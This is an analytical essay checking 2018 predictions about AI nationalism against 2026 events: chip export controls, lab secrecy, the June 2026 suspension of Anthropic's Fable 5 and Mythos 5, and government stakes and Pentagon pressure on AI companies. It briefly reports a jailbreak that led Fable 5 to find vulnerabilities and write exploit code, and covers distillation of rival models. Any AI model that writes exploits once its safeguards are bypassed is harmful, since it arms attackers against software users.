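In November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be only $4,000 each, far below the normal price, so the Hong Kong figure may be too high or include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China.

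### Have the controls slowed China?

Chips clearly get past the controls. Phenomenal World puts the Chinese black market in AI chips at $1 billion. At roughly $30,000 per chip, that would be about 33,000 chips, enough to matter to one developer but small for a country. Smuggling is hard to measure, though, and a single large case could change the estimate. Chinese universities on an American blacklist have also obtained Nvidia chips, according to procurement records described in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026).

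Chinese companies would have less reason to smuggle if they could get enough good chips at home. In June 2025 Kessler, an official responsible for the controls, told Congress that he estimated Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. That estimate is now old, and by August 2026 James was describing domestic chips as having cornered the Chinese market. But a large market share is weak evidence of ample supply when the government keeps foreign competitors out, and Chinese companies still wanted more computing power than they had.

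Chinese companies have built strong models despite the controls. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was roughly competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4 and far more efficient, according to Phenomenal World.

One strong Chinese model doesn't show that the controls achieved almost nothing. Nobody knows how much better Chinese models would be if Chinese developers had been free to buy any chip. Those developers may also have caught up partly by training on the outputs of American models, and American laboratories have stronger, unreleased models. Benchmarks measure the quality of a company's best model, but a shortage of chips also limits how many customers the company can serve and how many experiments it can run.

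#### Buying time or speeding up self-sufficiency

The case for the controls is that computing power is the part of AI a government can most easily withhold. Research spreads in papers and software spreads online, but advanced chips come from a handful of factories that took decades to develop. Even if China eventually produces its own advanced chips, the United States gains several years in which its companies can train larger models and serve more people.

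The argument against the controls is that they give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise have won. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to choose a slower domestic chip over Nvidia's. Huang made this argument for years, and in April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). His obvious commercial interest in the conclusion doesn't make the argument wrong.

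Phenomenal World also argues that DeepSeek-R1 counts against the controls either way. If DeepSeek managed without restricted American chips, the controls don't stop innovation, and if it used them, the controls don't work. But DeepSeek reported training the model underlying R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2022 rules and could sell to China until October 2023. If so, its success is stronger evidence that the 2022 limit was badly drawn than that export controls in general don't work.

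China's treatment of the H200 is better evidence. When the United States offered to sell this powerful chip, China restricted imports to protect its own industry, even though Chinese companies wanted it, so American sales could do little to keep China dependent. Supporters of controls can reasonably say that China had sought self-sufficiency since it launched the Big Fund in 2014, long before the 2022 rules. Opponents can reply that China became so determined because it had seen the United States cut off ZTE, Huawei and then the whole country.

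Both sides are probably partly right. The controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, and have also strengthened its existing policy of self-sufficiency. Controls on chipmaking machines are less open to the objection than controls on finished chips, because they limit what Huawei can produce as well as what its customers can import. How much the United States has gained depends on how soon China can make competitive chips in large numbers, and on whether a temporary lead in AI is worth much. If Ding is right that countries benefit mainly from adopting a technology widely, the number of chips available to ordinary businesses will matter more than which country has the best model.

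### Verdict

Hogarth's suggestion that Taiwan and the Korean peninsula would become more contested partly came true. TSMC and the South Korean memory chip makers are now central to the American effort to limit Chinese AI. But the dispute over Taiwan is much older than AI, and chips have barely changed the military stand-off between the two Koreas.

His prediction that governments would do more to block partnerships between domestic and foreign AI companies also partly came true. In 2019 the United States restricted American companies' dealings with Huawei, so Huawei lost access to Google's services on its new phones. The remote-access rules now limit contracts to supply Chinese developers with computing power. But these measures mostly restrict sales and services, and governments have seldom banned joint research or other partnerships outright.

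Both trends were visible in June 2018. Hogarth noted that the Pentagon had publicly raised concerns about AI technology going to China, and that Washington was considering emergency powers to stop business partnerships. He deserves some credit for seeing how much chips would matter to the rivalry, but he never mentioned export controls, even though the United States had just shown with ZTE how much damage they could do.

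## Unpublished research and restricted access to AI models

Governments can block chip exports, but in 2018 most AI research was free for anyone to read. Hogarth thought the most likely outcome was that some key machine learning research would no longer be published, because terrorists or rogue states could use it for cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. To illustrate the danger, he quoted a comparison between the atomic bomb and Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Unlike a bomb, a cyberweapon gives away its design when it is used, because the victim ends up with a copy of the code.

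He also suggested that if leading laboratories or countries kept their work secret, the resulting "Cold War dynamic" could favour the largest and most established states and companies, and so strengthen AI nationalism.

### How the leading companies stopped publishing

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and outsiders had already published a replica. OpenAI had described GPT-2's design in a paper at the start, so it was mainly withholding the model rather than the research.

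When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld the research. Its technical report omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected that to change.

Google became more secretive in the same period. Its researchers published the transformer, the design that GPT models use, in 2017. The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in February 2023 that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. Two years later the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One of its researchers told the newspaper that they could not imagine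 the company publishing the transformer paper now.

A Stanford-led team has tried to measure the change with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The team revised its criteria between the two editions, so the true fall may be smaller.

Companies have also delayed or restricted access to finished models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, according to Neowin's *Anthropic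 pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US export control order*.

#### Commerce, safety or geopolitics

The evidence is strongest for a commercial motive, because the companies admitted to it. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it hid the full reasoning from users and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. Google also began delaying publication soon after OpenAI had used Google's published research to build a rival product, ChatGPT.

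Safety explains fewer cases. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish work that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed up AI progress. That policy also protects its products, so it is hard to tell how much safety motivated it. The restriction of Mythos Preview is better evidence of a safety motive, since Anthropic presumably gave up sales. The charter that Hogarth quoted also predicted that sharing safety research would become more important, and the leading laboratories still publish a good deal of it.

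Geopolitics has affected who may use a model more than what researchers publish. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. But there is little sign that either company wrote vaguer papers mainly because of China.

### Models that anyone can download

Meanwhile, other companies were giving their models away. In 2023 Meta began releasing its Llama models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained parameters, and the French company Mistral also began releasing open-weight models. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 with a paper on how it had trained the model to reason, and it let users read R1's reasoning, while OpenAI was hiding the reasoning of its own models. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models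 since GPT-2.

Open-weight developers usually keep their training data secret, so outsiders can use and modify a model but cannot rebuild it. Some developers are also reconsidering open release. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

National rivalry has encouraged openness as well as secrecy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported American open-weight models partly for their "geostrategic value", because people abroad might otherwise build on Chinese ones. Chinese companies also have a practical reason to release open-weight models. They are short of chips, and customers who download a model run it on their own hardware.

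These releases limit what secrecy can achieve. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a country without a leading laboratory can still run a good model that nobody abroad can switch off. By contrast, users of a closed model suddenly lost access to it in June 2026.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer dates Mythos 5 to April, apparently confusing it with Mythos Preview.

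At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or letting any foreign person use it, as quoted by News Times (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, and HSF Kramer writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

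Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the US government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI.

#### What the government feared

Lutnick's letter did not explain his concern. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The administration said Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had not taken it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

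At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, and attributed the decision to the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). There may have been another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials believed a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that nobody had raised the issue with it.

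Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws it had found were minor and already known. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

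Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, hackers could have got everything the ban withheld by downloading a free model.

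The government could answer that the weakness in the safeguards mattered more than the particular flaws. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model that Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. Anthropic had also admitted that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually. But this would be an argument against releasing Fable 5 at all, and the government let it return after 18 days.

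Hoefer distinguishes two standards that a government could use to decide which models to control. It could control a model only if the model gives an adversary something new, or it could control any model with a dangerous capability, even if other models have the same one. The first standard requires detailed knowledge of what every other model can do. The second is easier to apply and lets the government act before a capability has spread, but it could cover almost every leading model. In his letter, Lutnick did not commit the government to either standard.

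#### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would temporarily limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

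The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

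The government therefore obtained a lot through a private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that some observers suspected the government had singled out Anthropic because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The limits on OpenAI's model two weeks later make that explanation less convincing, but don't rule it out.

#### The reaction abroad

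Axios reports that losing the models created uncertainty among American allies and weakened their cyber defences. The users approved on 26 June were American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when the controls ended. HSF Kramer warned businesses outside the United States that they could suddenly lose tools they relied on, and advised them to prepare.

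Kai-Fu Lee had forecast that countries without AI giants would depend on America or China for welfare payments. In June 2026 they instead needed an American official's permission to use a product they were paying for.

### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Bureau of Industry and Security has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about customers in China, and it sent some to Nvidia in 2025. The letters are quick to issue because, as Kessler told Congress, they do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

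Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the bureau require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The first ground fits badly with the ban, because the ban applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Chinese intelligence officer.

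The more basic dispute is about whether a model's user receives an export. If a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, American rules treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer, not the model's parameters or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call that a release of technology. The bureau itself had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export.

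The government's best argument is probably distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Each answer reveals little, but millions of them can transfer much of the model's ability. Harvard Law Review replies that giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. The comparison to software is good, although distilling a model may be much more practical than reconstructing a large program. The government had a stronger case about Anthropic's foreign employees, because some of them may work with the parameters directly.

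On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his evidence and asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked whether he had consulted and given public notice, as the law requires for controls on emerging technology. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, which restored Legion's access without settling the legal question.

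### Voluntary review, with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a different way to handle dangerous models. Under the order, officials must develop a secret test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.

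*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, places the 30-day period before a model's release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. News reports often describe it as 30 days before public release, which could come much later. The order also bars the use of its review provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

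Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers could decline to take part in a voluntary system, or that 30 days could be too short to find a problem. After June, however, few large developers would feel free to refuse. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process. Even cooperation might not protect a developer, because Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release and still received the letter.

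Officials completed the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the framework, that it applies only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models. The exemption makes sense as a way to help American open-weight developers compete with Chinese ones, but it is backwards as a security measure, because a company can fix or withdraw a closed model after release but cannot recall an open-weight one.

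The United States had once planned a more conventional control. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to the export control list, so exporting them to any country would have required a licence, according to JD Supra. This had a clearer legal basis than the June letter, since copying a model's parameters to a foreign computer plainly transfers the technology. But it would not have stopped a foreigner from asking a model questions, and a threshold based on training computation can miss a model that is dangerous because of better methods.

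The Trump administration never enforced this control and removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The remote-access rules published that day cover chip rental. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that these rules do not entirely overturn the bureau's older position on remote use. So by December the government had dropped its published rule for models but could still send another private letter.

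### The distillation dispute

Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities by questioning them systematically. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. If they are right, secrecy gives the leading laboratories much less protection, because customers can use a model's answers to copy some of its abilities.

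Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI and Anthropic object when rivals distil their models without permission, and their terms of service restrict using the models' answers to build competing models. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much unauthorised distillation has helped Chinese companies catch up. Answers from a stronger model are useful training material, but a developer still needs skilled engineers, a good base model and a lot of computing power to make use of them.

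The dispute adds a geopolitical reason to the commercial one American companies have for restricting their models. They can watch for suspicious accounts, hide more of a model's reasoning or delay its release. Each measure also hinders honest competitors and outside researchers.

### Verdict

"AI Nationalism" predicted that some key research would go unpublished to keep it from malicious users, which partly came true. The leading American companies no longer explain how they build their best models, but mainly to protect themselves from competitors. The trend was visible in June 2018, because OpenAI had announced in April that it expected to publish less.

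It is impossible to tell whether secrecy has rewarded the largest states and companies. They have done well, but their money and chips could explain this even if all research were still published, and open-weight models have helped smaller players keep up. Large technology companies were also clearly dominant in June 2018. The best support for Hogarth's forecast is the list of 26 June 2026, in which the US government chose who could use a leading model and gave American organisations priority. However, he expected laboratories to withhold their own work, and did not foresee a government forcing a company to withdraw a model already in public use.

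## State ownership, government pressure and antitrust law

Hogarth lists nationalisation last, as the policy governments had used least. By December 2026 no government had taken over a leading AI company, but in June 2026 President Trump talked publicly about taking shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Several governments had also already found ways to control technology companies without nationalising them.

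### Four ways to control a company

A state can control a company without owning all of it, or any of it:

- Full ownership lets the state appoint the directors, set the budget and decide what the company builds and for whom.
- A minority stake gives the state votes and a part of the profits. Other shareholders can outvote it, so its influence depends on what else it can offer or threaten.
- A special share, often called a "golden share", carries extra rights, such as a veto over certain decisions or a seat on the board. Those rights can make a tiny stake powerful.
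- Direction without ownership relies on contracts or emergency law. A government can refuse to buy from a company unless it changes its terms, or order it to do something.

Full ownership is the hardest of these to achieve in the United States. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, so taking over companies valued at hundreds of billions of dollars would be very expensive.

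### The American stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, or about 433 million shares at $20.47 each. The government had already promised Intel this money. Some $5.7 billion was unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and the other $3.2 billion was for making secure chips for the government. The subsidies had not originally required Intel to give up any shares, though the government also dropped some of the conditions on the grants.

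The government got no seat on Intel's board and promised to vote with the board on most matters. It received a warrant that lets it buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years. This gives Intel's other shareholders a reason to keep the factories.

The government's informal power was probably greater. Two weeks before the deal, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump, agreed to the deal and kept his job.

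Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, during a broad rally in chip stocks, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. A rise of that size would make the government's stake worth more than $40 billion.

The Intel deal was one of many. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, that the administration holds stakes of some kind in about 20 private companies, including miners and quantum computing firms. Few of them develop AI models.

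### Special shares in China and America

Hogarth mentioned talk of the Chinese government taking 1% "special management shares" in technology companies, which it later did. In 2020 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company, and gained the right to appoint a director and veto some decisions about content and financing. In 2021 another bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. State investors later took similar stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba.

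These shares mostly concern what Chinese people read and watch. ByteDance is also one of China's leading AI developers, and a state-appointed director could presumably influence its AI work. But the government already had plenty of power over such companies, so a director mainly gives it earlier information and a say before decisions are final.

The United States now has a golden share too, in US Steel. Trump obtained it in 2025 when he allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company, and it lets the president veto plans to move US Steel's headquarters, close certain plants or send jobs abroad.

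### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. Britain had already forced Nexperia to sell Newport Wafer Fab. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister became the first to use a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods, taking the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year. He said he feared that the company would move technology and production out of Europe.

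A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management, so Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer run it. American pressure may have contributed. According to court documents, US officials had told the Dutch government in June that Zhang would probably have to go for Nexperia to avoid American export restrictions.

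China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packages most of the company's chips. Carmakers in several countries began to run short of these simple, cheap parts. On 19 November, after talks with China, the minister suspended his order, but the court's measures remained in place. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into how the company had been run.

Nexperia's chips switch and regulate current and have little to do with advanced AI, but the case is relevant to Hogarth's forecast. It shows how a state can take control of a company without buying it, and how damaging that can be when part of the company is in a rival country. Any government that seized an AI company with foreign chips, data centres or staff would face the same problem.

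### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2018 Hogarth used a dispute over military AI to illustrate the tension between states and companies. More than 4,000 Google employees had protested against the company's work for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The government did not punish Google. Eight years later, the Pentagon responded very differently when Anthropic refused its terms.

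American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with surveillance data.

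On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems, or he might compel it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies to meet defence needs. It is hard to reconcile treating Claude as too dangerous to use with treating it as essential to defence.

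Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The government had never before applied that designation to an American company, according to the March court order reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*.

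#### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts (Anthropic, 2026). It won in California and lost in Washington, DC.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government had first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door after installation. It later dropped most of that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust the company. Lin also noted that, right after the designation, the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic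 and told it they were "very close".

In Washington, the appeals court ruled 2–1 on 25 September that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of such a risk. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation during an active military conflict, weighing the Pentagon's needs against the financial harm to one company (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

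The Pentagon's supporters argue that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves the right to decide which lawful operations its product may support. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for military operations (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer, 2026). According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that if the Washington decision stands, the government could punish any American company for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

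Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, and it has a good reason to. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, so even if Claude has no back door, the Pentagon would find it hard to check whether a new version had become less willing to help with weapons. But that doesn't justify stopping a defence contractor from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The broader the ban, the more it looks like an attempt to make an example of Anthropic.

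The administration was divided. In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would probably agree, because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the judges decide, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

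The government tried to use its power as a customer to decide how a private company's model could be used, but it took no shares and did not run the company, so this was not nationalisation. Hogarth's list includes becoming an important customer of national champions, but only to support them. He did not consider that a government could also use its contracts to discipline one. This power proved limited in the dispute, because Anthropic kept its two restrictions even though it lost its military business.

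### Should the American public own part of the AI companies?

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, politicians began to discuss whether the government should own part of the company. At the start of June 2026 Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, announced a bill for an American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The fund would pay dividends to the public and have votes and board seats. Sanders wanted the government to use these to block decisions that harm Americans. A company that paid by issuing new shares would have to double its total number of shares to give the government half, which would halve every existing shareholder's percentage stake.

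On 5 June Trump said the public could become a partner of the AI companies. "It would be a beautiful thing," he told reporters, as quoted by Lichtenberg. He had voluntary stakes in mind, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, and said he and Sanders were not far apart on some of the economics.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). In April 2026 the company proposed a public wealth fund. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Altman wanted other leading AI companies to contribute the same share, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

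A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. That would be a modest gift to households, but it would give the company a valuable connection to the government.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made the most complete proposal in August. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), they argue that the two companies may never make lasting profits, because their models are expensive to train and lose their lead within months, while competitors give similar ones away. If investors abandon the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to turn their research divisions into national laboratories and run their data centres like public water or electricity utilities. Congress would oversee the research, and pay would fall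 to civil service levels.

| Proposal | Government's share | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's "partnership" | No figure | No stake in a leading AI laboratory announced |
| OpenAI's public fund | 5% of each leading AI company | No agreement announced; the plan would probably need an act of Congress |
| Bernie Sanders's bill | 50%, as a compulsory tax | Not law |
| Schneier and Nathan Sanders | All of OpenAI and Anthropic, if investors reject them | Neither company had failed |

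#### Arguments for and against public stakes

The case for public ownership is that AI may move a great deal of income from workers to shareholders, and most people own few shares. A tax on profits could also fund payments to the public, but it would raise little from companies that reinvest everything or lose money. Shares can rise in value even before a company makes a profit, though they can also fall. OpenAI's documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Lichtenberg, who suggests that a government stake in such a company could amount to a bailout.

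David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill, though he joked that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public about jobs. He thinks state ownership would speed up a merging of companies and government that has already begun. He mainly fears that a government that controls the AI people use for information could rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. This objection is strong against full nationalisation and Sanders's proposed 50% stake with board seats, but weaker against a 5% stake without votes. The Anthropic dispute also shows that a government can put heavy pressure on an AI company without owning any of it.

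A financial stake creates a different problem, because the government also regulates these companies. If it owned part of OpenAI, it would lose money by delaying an OpenAI model it considered dangerous. It might also favour OpenAI over competitors. Owning an equal share of every leading company would remove that favouritism. But the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, argues in *AI* that such ownership could weaken competition, because government directors would have an interest in the profits of the whole industry. It compares the arrangement to one person serving as a director of two competitors, which American law bans.

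Schneier and Nathan Sanders avoid part of this problem, since a public laboratory would not need to make a profit. But AI researchers can earn far more than civil servants, and many would leave if other private laboratories survived. They accept that some researchers would go, but if the best ones left, the government would own little more than ageing models and data centres.

### Rivalry abroad or money at home

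Hogarth expected states to take control of AI companies because they feared falling behind other states. That motive fits the Intel case fairly well. Congress passed the CHIPS Act largely to reduce American dependence on Asian factories and keep ahead of China, and Intel is the main American-owned company that can still make advanced processors. The motive also fits the Nexperia case, where the Dutch government worried about losing production to China.

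The 2018 forecast does not describe the 2026 debate over public stakes. Trump told reporters that if the American people could benefit from AI's success, "they're going to like it better." Sanders wanted to share the gains and give the public a veto. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) links the proposed stake to scrutiny in Washington over the misuse of advanced models and over whether Americans would benefit from the industry's huge valuations. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making money.

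China came up mostly as a warning. Sacks, one of the debate's best-known participants, wrote that America would not win the AI race if it beat China but ended up with a Chinese-style system of social control. Rivalry with China thus gave him a reason to oppose state ownership.

Hogarth had noticed the domestic problem, writing that the largest multinationals' reported tax rates had fallen from 34% to 24% since 2000 and that inequality in both America and China was near its historic peak. But he thought sharing the gains from AI would be hardest for countries with no AI giants to tax. He did not foresee that sharing them would become an argument for public ownership in the United States, the country with the most AI giants.

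### Verdict on ownership

Governments had not nationalised key AI companies by December 2026. They bought minority stakes and special shares, mostly in chipmakers, miners and social media companies, and used contracts and emergency law to pressure others. The trend towards part-ownership was just visible in June 2018, when Hogarth reported talk of 1% shares in China. He deserves some credit for taking nationalisation seriously when few people did. By 2026 Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, was telling other technology leaders that the government would nationalise their companies.

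### The antitrust prediction

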